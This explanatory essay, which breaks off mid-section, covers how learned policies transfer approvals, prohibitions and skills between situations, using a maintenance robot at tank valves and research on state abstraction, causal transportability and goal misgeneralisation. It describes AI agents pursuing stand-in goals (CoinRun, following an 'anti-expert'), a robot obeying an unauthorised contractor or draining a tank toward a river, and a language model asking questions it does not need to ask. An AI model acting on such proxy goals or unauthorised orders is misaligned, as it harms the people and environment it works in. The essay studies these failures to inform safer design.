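# Limiting what a learned policy carries from one situation to another in safety-critical systems

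## What a learned policy shares between situations, and why designers limit it

A learned policy is the rule a machine-learning system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Engineers train the system on a limited set of situations instead of writing the rule by hand, and the system then has to act in situations outside that set. Transfer means using what the system learned in one situation in another. For example, a robot that practised on one valve and can turn a second has transferred a skill. A large research field tries to increase transfer, since a policy that works only where it trained is of little use. In safety-critical work, where a wrong action can injure someone or pollute a river, designers also have to prevent some transfer, such as a system treating a human's permission to open one tank on Monday as a reason to open another on Thursday.

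A policy over-transfers when it carries something it learned into a situation where that does not hold, and under-transfers when it fails to carry something into a situation where it does hold. Making a policy treat more situations alike reduces under-transfer but makes over-transfer more likely. Over-transfer is usually the more dangerous error for permissions, and under-transfer is usually the more dangerous one for prohibitions. For example, a robot that learned to stay away from leaking gas in one building but does not apply this in the next has under-transferred, and this could lead to someone's death.

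### A drain valve on an empty tank

A maintenance robot works on an industrial site with many storage tanks. During a cleaning job, its supervisor tells it that it may open the drain valve on one empty tank. This is an approval, meaning a human's permission for an action, given in a particular situation. The scope of an approval is the set of actions and situations it covers. This approval should also cover an identical valve on another empty tank across the site, because sending the robot back to ask would waste the supervisor's time. It should not cover a full tank, a different task (such as a pressure test, for which the valve must stay shut), or an order from a passing contractor with no authority over the tanks.

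A feature is any one property of a situation that a policy can use. Sharing across a feature's values means treating situations that differ only in that feature as the same, so that what the robot learned in one applies in the other. The designer has to choose whether to share across each feature, and has to make that choice separately for each thing that might transfer.

| Feature | Share movement skills across its values? | Share the approval across its values? |
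|---|---|---|
| Map position of the valve | Yes; identical valves turn the same way anywhere | Yes, if position stands for nothing else that matters |
| Fill level of the tank | Mostly; liquid behind a valve can change the force the arm needs | No; the supervisor approved opening an empty tank |
| Task | Yes | No |
| Who approved | Yes | No; another person's order needs its own authority |
| Time | Yes | Only while the conditions of the approval last |

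The two columns disagree in most rows, so a single setting for how much the robot generalises cannot suit both. A setting high enough to make the robot good with unfamiliar valves would also make it drain full tanks based only on what a stranger says.

Industrial safety has long used written permits to keep permission for one job from carrying over to another. HSE's *Permits to work*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, describes a document that authorises certain people to do specific work within a set time, with new declarations where necessary when a shift hands over or the work overruns. In the United States, OSHA's *Permitting process*, a federal rule for confined spaces in construction, requires the supervisor named on the permit to sign it before anyone enters, and the permit may not last longer than the task it covers. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists ways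 permits can lead to a major accident, and several amount to over-transfer: people use the wrong type of permit, staff without authority perform permit functions, or a crew starts work before meeting the permit's terms, for instance because nobody drained the lines.

Real permits are stricter than the table in one row, map position. The American rule 29 CFR 1926.1206, copied in CustomsMobile's *Entry permit*, requires a permit to identify the particular space as well as the purpose, date, duration and people going in, so a permit for one vessel does not cover an identical vessel beside it. This under-transfer is deliberate, but it means more permits to issue, and HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* advises sites to plan for an overload of permits at the start of a shift. A robot that needed a new permit for every valve would add to that overload. The table's "yes" for map position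 therefore assumes that avoiding the extra permits is worth more than whatever a person on the spot would have noticed.

### How a policy learns, and why it must generalise

In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s of the world. ("Deep" means that a neural network computes the policy.) In imitation learning, a teacher, human or machine, demonstrates what to do, and training makes the policy's outputs more like the teacher's. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of data, most often a language model, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. These methods overlap.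 For example, in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on the actions of a larger one, which is also imitation learning.

No training method can cover every situation a policy will meet. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that an agent in the real world will likely never see exactly the same state twice. For the robot, the light may have moved, the arm may start a few degrees off, or the handle may have rusted a little since last week. A policy that acted only on exact matches would almost never act, so it has to treat some different situations as the same, and the open question is which ones.

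It seems natural for a policy to share what it learns between similar situations, but similarity depends on how one describes them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry much the same risk of cancer, and a description that records size as a single number places them close together. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, that description would be wrong, and a better one would place them far apart. The robot's tanks present the same problem, since two neighbouring tanks are close together on the map but, if one is empty and the other full, differ in every way that matters to the supervisor.

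Researchers use "context" for the features that do not change while the robot works. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) splits each state into a pair, s = (s′, c), where s′ changes from moment to moment and c is the context, which can be the task, the goal or the environment. The context is drawn at the start of an episode (one run at a task) and stays fixed throughout, and the policy may or may not be able to observe it. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose context includes the location, weather, time of day and destination. Its makers may be able to train it only in certain cities, but it still has to drive in others.

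For the maintenance robot, the site, the task and the person who gave the order are context, but a tank's fill level is not. If someone refills the tank while the robot is crossing the yard, an approval that was valid when the robot set off will have lapsed by the time it arrives.

By default, learned policies often share too little across contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning tends to overfit to the context, producing behaviour that works in the training contexts and fails in others. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an experiment in which two simulated agents learned to collect a reward in a room. During training, agent A's reward could be anywhere, while agent B's was always in the southern quadrant. When tested with the reward in different places,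 over 1,000 simulated runs per agent, agent A did well everywhere, while agent B did well in the south but worse elsewhere. This is under-transfer across map position, and a robot that practised only on valves in the south yard could have the same problem with valves elsewhere. In this experiment, varying the reward's position during training was enough to prevent it.

### Why the training data leave the choice open

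Suppose the robot's log holds twenty valve openings that the supervisor allowed and twenty that she refused. Every allowed case had an empty tank on the north side, during the cleaning job, on her own order, in the morning. Every refused case had a full tank on the south side, during another job, on someone else's order, at night. The rule "open only if the tank is empty" fits all forty cases. So does "open only on the north side", or a rule that requires any combination of the five conditions. That makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 rules that fit the log perfectly, but they give conflicting answers in almost every new case that mixes conditions from the two groups.

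The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a setting underspecified when several features each allow 100% accuracy on the training set, and nothing in the set determines which to rely on when they predict different answers. It adds that someone free to choose the deployment task could therefore always defeat the learner by choosing a task that depends on a feature the learner ignored.

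Testing the rules on a held-back part of the log does not help, because the same coincidences appear there and all 31 rules pass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this problem in machine learning generally. One training set and one type of model can yield many different fitted models with equivalent scores on held-out data, and arbitrary training choices that do not affect the score can still have substantial effects once the model is in use. A learner that has settled on the wrong rule may still follow it competently, which researchers call mis-generalisation.

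A case that differs from the allowed ones in only one feature does help. One refusal at a full tank, with everything else as in the allowed cases, eliminates every rule that ignores fill level, leaving 16. One allowed opening on the south side, otherwise like the rest, eliminates the rules that require the north side, leaving 8. Three more refusals, one each for task, person and time, would leave one rule. But somebody had to pick those five cases and know the right answer to each, so the knowledge of what the approval covers came from that person.

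Kirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning as a whole. They argue that without assumptions about how new contexts relate to old ones, "better generalisation" is not a well-defined aim, and improving it in some settings could harm it in others. If the designer does not choose these assumptions, they will be determined by accidents of the training run.

### Movement skills and safe behaviour transfer differently

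A policy that has learned to do a job safely may not carry the safety over to new situations as well as the skill. Slutzky and colleagues tested this by training pairs of students, one on a safe teacher and one on an unsafe teacher, and then giving both students new tasks. In one experiment, the students flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. Both teachers steered for the target, but only the safe one avoided certain forbidden cubes of airspace. On targets from training, both students copied their teachers closely, with imitation errors (the distance between the student's output and the teacher's) of about 0.6 for the safe teacher and 0.3 for the unsafe one. On new targets, the errors rose to about 145 for the safe teacher and 25 for the unsafe one. With a different safe teacher, which had learned to cope with the worst outside disturbances, the error on new targets was 194.

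The same team found a similar but less dramatic effect in a language-model experiment. A small model learned office tasks in customer-management software, such as creating an account, from a teacher that either did or did not follow safety requirements like warning the user about an invalid email address. With the safe teacher, the small model's errors rose from 16.5 on familiar tasks to 25.9 on new ones. With the unsafe teacher, they rose only from 15.8 to 16.9.

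Their explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour without safety requirements. If the target moves a metre, the direct route hardly changes, but the safe route may have to pass on the other side of an obstacle. For a simple class of control problems, they compare the mappings from task to controller with and without safety requirements. They use each mapping's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the controller to change in the task. Under certain conditions, the constant with safety requirements is at least a known factor times the constant without them. This factor can be arbitrarily large. It can also be below one, in which case the theorem does not show that safety is harder, although the estimated ratio of the two constants was consistently above one in their simulations.

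This is decent evidence for a fairly narrow claim. It concerns only imitation learning, and imitation error measures distance from a teacher, not collisions. Still, given this evidence, a robot's skill with an unfamiliar valve is no reason to think that its caution also transferred.

### The valve above the river

Map position was the only feature in the table with a "yes" in both columns. Suppose that every valve the robot has dealt with so far drains into the site's treatment plant, but one valve at the eastern edge drains towards a river. A tank can still hold some residue when its gauge reads empty, and that residue is harmless in the treatment plant but might do harm in the river.

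Regulators already base drainage rules on where a drain leads. The American spill-prevention rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) cover rainwater that collects inside the containment walls around oil storage. If a drain would bypass the treatment system and lead to a storm drain or open watercourse, the operator must normally keep the bypass valve sealed, inspect the water before draining it, and open and reseal the valve under responsible supervision, even if the water is supposed to be clean.

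The robot's data doesn't include the drain's destination, because until now it was always the same. Position is the only recorded feature that distinguishes the river valve from the others, so it stands in for destination. If the designers follow the table and remove position from whatever governs the approval, the robot can't tell the river valve from the rest and opens it. If they keep position, the robot has to ask again at every harmless valve on the site. The forum post *Worrying about the Vase* describes a problem of this second kind, in which an incomplete whitelist (a list of the effects an agent may have) leads to missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour. How many missed opportunities one should accept to avoid one spill depends on how serious each error is relative to the other.

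If designers record where each drain leads, they can leave out its position. This solves the river problem, but it requires someone who knows about the river. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut explains why designers will not always have such knowledge. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and that later encounters a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit everything the robot has seen. Plaut grants that its makers could add vases to the training data, but they cannot add every object it might meet, and new ones keep appearing. On the industrial site, the next missing feature might be a cracked pipe below a drain or a crew working in the pit the drain empties into, and more practice at the old valves would not reveal either to the robot.

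## How to decide which features may be shared

Nobody can list every feature that might matter at an industrial site, but designers can define exactly what it means to ignore a feature they have recorded and work out what goes wrong if the robot ignores it. Reinforcement-learning researchers do this with a state abstraction, a function φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s). The learner then treats all the states in a group alike. For example, removing map position from the robot's inputs groups together states that differ only in position.

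### Groupings that preserve the best policy

The standard account is Li, Walsh and Littman's *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual model of an agent that moves between states by acting and collects rewards on the way. The paper defines five conditions under which two states may share a group, and their short follow-up, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restates them. Several of the conditions use the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards.

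| Condition | Two states may share a group if they have the same | Does planning with the groups give a best policy for the original problem? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | rewards, and chances of moving to each group | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | action values under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | action values under the best policy | Yes |
| φ_a* | best action, with the same value | Yes |
| φ_π* | best action | Not always |

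The table lists the conditions from strictest to loosest, and any grouping that meets one also meets all those below it (*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The strictest, φ_model, preserves the dynamics and rewards. It requires that, for any two states s and s′ in the same group and every action a, R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and a leads into each group G with the same probability from s as from s′.

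As the bottom row shows, a planner can miss the best policy even when the grouping preserves the best action in every state. Suppose the robot stands at a junction where the left path leads to a tank worth 5 points to drain and the right path to a tank worth nothing. The best action at both tanks is to open the valve, so φ_π* allows them to share a group. If they do, both paths lead to the same group, and a planner that uses only the groups cannot distinguish the better path. φ_a* also requires equal value, so it puts the tanks in separate groups.

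People still use the loosest condition, which groups states by best action, because it is easier to check. Jong and Stone, who proposed it, pointed out that it requires only a learned policy, while the model condition requires the true model of the environment.

Walsh and colleagues compared three of the conditions in a small grid world whose states have four features: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Grouping states by optimal action values kept the colour and both coordinates. Grouping by best action and its value kept only the coordinates, and grouping by best action alone kept one coordinate, which was too little to plan with. The colour affected only the penalty for an action that the best policy never takes, so an agent that always follows that policy can ignore it. A safety engineer, however, might want to know how large the penalty for a bad action would be.

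The same paper uses these groupings for transfer. Its algorithm solves several source problems, finds which features matter in each, and keeps a feature in the new problem if it mattered in any of them. This rule is cautious, but Walsh and colleagues note that the features it keeps may not be enough when there are few sources or the target is unusual. At the industrial site, every source valve drains into the treatment plant, so the algorithm would never find that the drain's destination matters.

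All five conditions also require exact equality, which is rare at real sites. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies groups of nearly equivalent states, which raises the problem of how to measure similarity.

### Approvals need their own condition

None of these conditions ensures that a policy distinguishes authorized orders from unauthorized ones. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for draining a tank that is due for cleaning and nothing for waiting. In one state, the supervisor, who has authority over the tank, gives the order. In another, a passing contractor without that authority gives it, and everything else is the same. Draining the tank has the same physical result and earns the same 10 points in both states, so even φ_model, the strictest condition in the table, allows them to share a group. The grouping preserves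 the best action for the task, but the robot also drains the tank when the contractor orders it.

Putting the approval into the reward fixes this only if the penalty for an unapproved opening exceeds anything the robot could gain by opening the valve, and designers have to ensure this for every task they add later. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, opening the valve on the contractor's order earns 7 points instead of 10, and every condition except φ_π* now separates the two states. But even when the robot can distinguish them, it still opens the valve because opening earns more than waiting.

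It is simpler to state the requirement directly. Let C(s) be the set of actions approved in state s. Then a grouping that governs approvals must satisfy

φ(s) = φ(s′) only if C(s) = C(s′).

In words, two states may share a group only if the same actions are approved in both.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) sets a condition for grouping states for a shield, a program that stops a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. Two states may share a group only if they have the same safety labels and the same enabled actions (those available to the agent in that state). The condition concerns safety rather than permission, but if a designer counts only approved actions as enabled, states in a group must also have the same approved actions.

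They also require that states in a group lead to the same groups with the same possible probabilities. Whether approvals need this depends on when the robot checks them. If it checks at the moment of opening, it needs only to determine whether the approval holds now. If it is planning a trip across the yard, it also needs the chance that someone will refill the tank before it arrives, so it can't group a tank on a busy filling line with an idle one, even if both are empty and approved when it sets off.

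### Separate groupings for dynamics, task values and approvals

The shield in that work receives only the group a state belongs to, while the policy it restrains can use the whole state. This arrangement also suits the maintenance robot, because different things it learns depend on different features. For example, whether a trip is worth making depends on the distance to the valve, which doesn't affect the supervisor's permission.

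In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) group states according to the question asked. Their example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid. If the only question is whether the battery will run out, states with and without the passenger can share a group, and so can some neighbouring positions. Someone planning the delivery needs to keep those states apart. The researchers add that no automatic abstraction method can be expected to work for every model regardless of its structure and the property in question.

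A policy needs at least three groupings of states, because the features that can be shared differ for dynamics, task values and approvals. A single grouping would have to keep two states apart whenever any of the three does, which multiplies the number of cases. For example, a site might have 100 valve positions, 2 fill levels, 3 tasks and 5 people who might give orders. If the valve's movement depends only on fill level, the robot has 2 cases to learn. If approvals depend on fill level, task and person, they need 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 cases. Task values might depend on position, fill level and task, which makes 600. A single grouping for all three needs every combination, or 3,000 cases, and the robot would have to learn how the valve moves separately in each one instead of in just 2.

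Separate groupings take work to maintain. A single error in the approval grouping can also undo their benefit, and the error will not show up in task performance, because the task never depended on the approval.

### Marking what differs between two settings

State abstraction compares states within a model that the designer already has, so it helps less when the robot moves to a new site, which may need a different model. Research on causality can help there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another, a property they call transportability.

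The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value given its causes. The analyst adds a mark, called a selection node, to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations, and assumes that each unmarked variable has the same mechanism in both. A result carries over without adjustment if it does not depend on any marked mechanism. If it does, the analyst may still be able to correct for the difference.

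Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the correction with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, the effect of treatment x on outcome y in New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here z is age, the asterisk denotes New York, and do(x) means someone sets the treatment to x instead of observing it. The analyst takes the effect at each age from Los Angeles and the mix of ages from New York.

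The same formula works for tanks. Suppose opening a drain upsets the treatment plant in 1% of cases when the residue is rinse water and in 11% when it is oil. If a tenth of the tanks at the first site hold oil residue, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If half the tanks at a second site hold oil residue and nothing else differs, the rate there is 6%. The robot's designers can calculate this before the robot opens any valves at the second site.

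At the river valve, the mechanism that differs is the one that sets the drain's destination, so the designers mark it. They leave the handle and the flow of residue unmarked. The robot may therefore carry over its skill at turning the valve and its estimate of how much residue will run out. The harm from opening depends on the destination, so the estimate of harm needs correcting. But every drain in the new setting leads to the river, and the formula reduces to

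P\*(harm | do(open)) = P(harm | do(open), river).

The robot's log has no river cases, so it can't be used to estimate the right-hand side. Someone has to test the residue or ask a person who knows the river. The supervisor gave approval believing that the residue would go to the treatment plant, so the approval also depends on the marked mechanism, and the robot must not carry that approval over.

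The method also shows why map position is a poor stand-in for destination. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, nobody recorded age, but the trial recorded language skill, which correlates with age. A New Yorker may be much older or younger than a Los Angeles resident with the same skill, so the effect at a given skill level in one city may not hold in the other. Similarly, if a robot learns to be careful at the eastern edge of one site because of that site's plumbing, the lesson may not apply at the next site, where the river could be to the west.

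A missed difference can reverse a decision. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, discuss using data from Houston to choose drugs for heart patients in Boston, and warn that the best treatment in one city may not be the best in the other if unobserved factors such as diet differ. When such a hidden factor affects several mechanisms, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) requires a mark on each one. At the site, a new cleaning crew might leave more residue and also knock the gauges out of adjustment, and a designer who marked only the residue would keep trusting the gauges.

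According to *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a self-driving car's control policies over abstract states can transfer directly from simulation, but the parts that interpret camera images need some data from real roads.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) connects the two theories. It proves that, under certain assumptions, keeping only the variables that are causes of the reward gives a φ_model grouping that is valid in every environment of a family. For movement and task values, this is about as good a method as one could hope for. It doesn't help with approvals unless the designer has made approval a cause of the reward.

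The main weakness of the causal method is that someone has to know where to put the marks. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge this and show that data cannot always show where the marks belong. Any data that fit the diagram with language skill also fit the one with age, yet the two diagrams require different corrections. The 31 rules that fit the robot's log present the same difficulty, and in both cases only outside knowledge resolves it.

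### When to carry an approval over and when to ask

Even with good knowledge of the site, designers will often be unsure whether an approval still holds. Let p be the chance that it does not, H the harm if the robot acts on it anyway, and q the cost of asking. Suppose for now that asking always settles the matter. Acting without asking has an expected harm of p × H, and asking costs q whatever the answer. The robot should therefore carry the approval over only if

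p × H < q, or equivalently p < q / H.

If interrupting the supervisor once does harm of q = 1 and opening the wrong valve does harm of H = 10,000, the robot should act without asking only when p is below 0.01%. For an approval of a route across the yard, where a wrong turn does harm of H = 10, the limit is 10%. When p is between these limits in both cases, the robot should ask before opening the valve but choose the route without asking.

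The robot can also do nothing. Let B be the benefit of opening the valve when the approval covers it. Asking yields (1 − p) × B − q on average, so it is better than doing nothing only if p < 1 − q / B. With B = 20, that limit is 95%. The robot should open the valve without asking when p is below 0.01%, ask when p is between 0.01% and 95%, and do nothing when p is above 95%.

This method predates current AI agents. Horvitz developed it for software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, with a meeting scheduler called LookOut as the main example. Mutlu, who teaches the method in a university course on interaction design, describes the result as two probability thresholds that separate acting, asking and waiting.

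The rule is hard to use because a limit of 0.01% is very low. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that p is below this limit, a site would need roughly 30,000 trouble-free openings similar to the new one. For serious harms, confidence therefore has to come mostly from knowing the mechanisms, such as where the pipes go.

Asking may also fail to settle the matter. If the supervisor wrongly says yes in a fraction e of the cases where the approval does not hold, the expected loss from asking is q + p × e × H, and the limit for acting without asking becomes q / ((1 − e) × H). At e = 0.5 it doubles to 0.02%. A robot with a careless supervisor should therefore ask less at low risks, because its questions achieve less. At p = 1%, however, the harm that remains after asking averages 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50, more than the 20 that could be gained by opening the valve, so the robot should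 leave it shut until someone has inspected the drain.

### Why prohibitions can be shared more freely

Suppose the supervisor has forbidden the robot to open a certain valve, and it comes to a similar one. Let r be the chance that the prohibition does not hold there, and L the loss if the robot needlessly refuses. As before, if r × L < q, the robot should carry the prohibition over without asking. A needless refusal usually loses only the benefit of the job, so let L = 20. The limit on r is then 5%, 500 times the 0.01% limit for approvals.

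The difference is even greater when nobody is available to answer. The expected loss is then r × L for refusing and (1 − r) × H for opening the valve. With L = 20 and H = 10,000, the robot should keep refusing until it is about 99.8% sure that the prohibition does not apply.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds this asymmetry into how it groups states. Every unsafe state the agent has explored must go in an unsafe group, but safe states may go there too, up to a maximum rate that the designer sets. A designer can treat approvals similarly. If a group has to mix states with different approvals, the robot may take only the actions approved in all of them. This breaks the equality condition above, but the robot then errs towards asking.

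*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that illustrates why there is a maximum rate. The experiment used Island Navigation, a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering unsafe states. An agent with no information about safety gave low values to risky and less risky states alike. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two states, avoiding failure but never reaching the goal. An agent with safety information explored much more of the world.

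The argument for sharing prohibitions fails when refusing does serious harm. If pressure is building in a tank and the robot will not open the relief valve because of a prohibition it learned during a pressure test, L may be 50,000 instead of 20. The limit on r then drops to 0.002%, which is stricter than the limit for approvals. Electric door locks present the same problem, and they generally unlock when the power fails because a locked door could trap people inside a burning building. Some prohibitions also forbid stopping, such as an order never to switch off a cooling pump. Applying that order to a pump that is leaking fuel would be dangerous. Whether a refusal is safe depends on the ratio of L to H, so designers should estimate that ratio first.

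### Sharing nothing unless allowed, or everything unless forbidden

Designers won't estimate p, H and q for every feature, so they need a default for the rest. They can share nothing across a feature unless someone has allowed it, or share everything unless someone has forbidden it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, this is the choice of whether an unexamined mechanism starts out marked or unmarked.

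Computer-security engineers have long preferred to refuse by default, which here means that nothing is shared unless the designers allow it. The best argument for this default is that its mistakes are easier to notice. If the designers forget to let an approval carry over to identical valves, the robot asks a needless question, the supervisor complains, and someone fixes the list the same day. If sharing is the default and they forget to stop an approval from carrying over to the river valve, nobody notices until the residue is in the water. Refusing by default also catches some differences that nobody thought of. Even if the designers have never heard of the river, the robot will ask at the river valve as long as they have not allowed sharing across map positions.

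The best objection to strict refusal is that it is impossible, because no two situations are identical and the robot would have to ask before every movement. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that if every mechanism is marked as possibly different between two populations, nothing learned in one can inform the other. A robot that asks too often may also make its supervisor careless. After fifty questions about harmless valves, she may approve a request about the valve above the river without looking.

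Sharing features unless they are forbidden is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A robot that tries its usual grip on an unfamiliar handle and fails can try again, and its designers can add an exception afterwards. Requiring permission for each new handle would keep the robot from using most of what it had learned. But a list of exceptions covers only problems that someone has foreseen or that have already occurred. That is tolerable for a slipped grip, but after a spill the designers would be adding the exception too late to prevent the damage.

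Given these objections, approvals of dangerous actions should probably not be shared by default, while movement skills probably should be. The two are grouped separately, so each can have its own default. Prohibitions can also be shared by default, except where refusing to act could do serious harm.

Refusing to share by default still leaves a gap, because the default can apply only to features the robot records. When two situations differ in a feature it doesn't record, such as whether a crew is in the pit below a drain, the robot automatically carries what it learned from one to the other. Even the strictest default will not make it ask first.

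## How a policy comes to rely on the wrong feature

Recording the right feature doesn't guarantee that a policy will use it. In the robot's log, the empty tanks were all on the north side, so a policy that checks fill level and one that checks map position would earn the same reward in training. Training tends to produce whichever is easier to learn. If the fill level is a small dial somewhere in a camera image and the position is two clean numbers, the policy will probably learn to check position. Nobody will notice as long as every northern tank is empty, but the robot may drain the first one that someone fills.

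*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) states the condition formally. Let R be the reward the designers intend and R′ a different one. In the training situations E, the best policies for R and R′ behave the same way, and the learned policy π behaves like both. In the new situations E′, the two best policies differ, and π behaves only like the best policy for R′. In the tank example, R rewards opening empty tanks and R′ rewards opening northern ones.

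### A coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still ran and jumped competently to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin.

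Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it on 55.50%, and the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a more direct test by making the coin invisible. Their agent scored almost the same, so it must have been collecting most of its coins by accident.

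The 100,000 levels differed in layout, enemies and obstacles, so the agent learned to handle levels it had never seen. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so nothing in training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues say mis-generalisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a stand-in that tracks the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They consider both conditions weak because almost every real problem meets them. Whether the agent then learns the stand-in depends mostly on what the network and training method make easy to learn.

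A stand-in for the real goal can be easier to learn because it is simpler to perceive or comes up more often. Another game from the same paper illustrates the second case. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

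Separating the two features in the training data works well in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, mis-generalisation fell sharply, and more randomisation reduced it further. It is surprising that 2% had so much effect. On Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that only goes right misses the coin in a little over 40% of randomised levels, so it would lose its reward in fewer than 1% of all training levels. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

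A small share of exceptions isn't always enough, however. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top-right corner, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the area was quite large. Nobody can yet predict how many exceptions a task needs, and in both games the researchers already knew which two features to separate.

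The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and they learned different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. An engineer who looked for the agent's goal by inspecting only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour.

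### Failures of skill and failures of goal

A policy can fail in a new situation because it loses its skill, or because it keeps its skill and uses it for the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues demonstrate both failures with a single agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changes each episode. It gains points for a correct sphere and loses points for a wrong one. In training, an "expert" bot often visited the spheres in the correct order alongside the agent, so following the bot earned points.

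When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and lost points at one sphere after another. This failure of goal did far more damage. It led to a large negative score, whereas standing still or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game. The agent's inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert.

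The maintenance robot could fail in the same way. If the person standing beside the tank was always the supervisor during training, the rule "do what the person beside the tank says" fits every training case. A robot that learned this rule would also obey a passing contractor, who takes the place of the anti-expert. The better the robot is at opening valves, the more harm it can do on his orders. More practice with the same supervisor would improve the robot's skill without correcting the rule.

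Telling the two failures apart in practice requires a definition of capability. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a model is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. By this test, an agent that needs only a little tuning to visit the right spheres failed because of its goal, while one that has to relearn navigation from scratch failed because it lacked the skill. The definition is loose because nobody has settled how much tuning counts as a little.

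Two of their other experiments are relevant to approvals. In the first, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples but never for shields, so the training data contained the information needed to learn the right goal. A policy can therefore learn a stand-in for the right goal even when the two don't coincide perfectly in the data. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

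Researchers gave a language model called Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating a sum with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask the user for each unknown. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was. It had learned that it must ask something before answering. A robot whose training jobs all began with a question to the supervisor might similarly learn to ask one every time, and would look cautious without having learned when caution is needed.

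### Predicting which feature an agent will follow

If designers could predict which stand-in a training run will favour, they would know which features to separate first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals in new settings from its training history. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach objects that each had a colour and a shape. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence, for 3 million steps each. Some mazes also held a distractor object that earned no reward. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first, if any, across 100 runs per pair.

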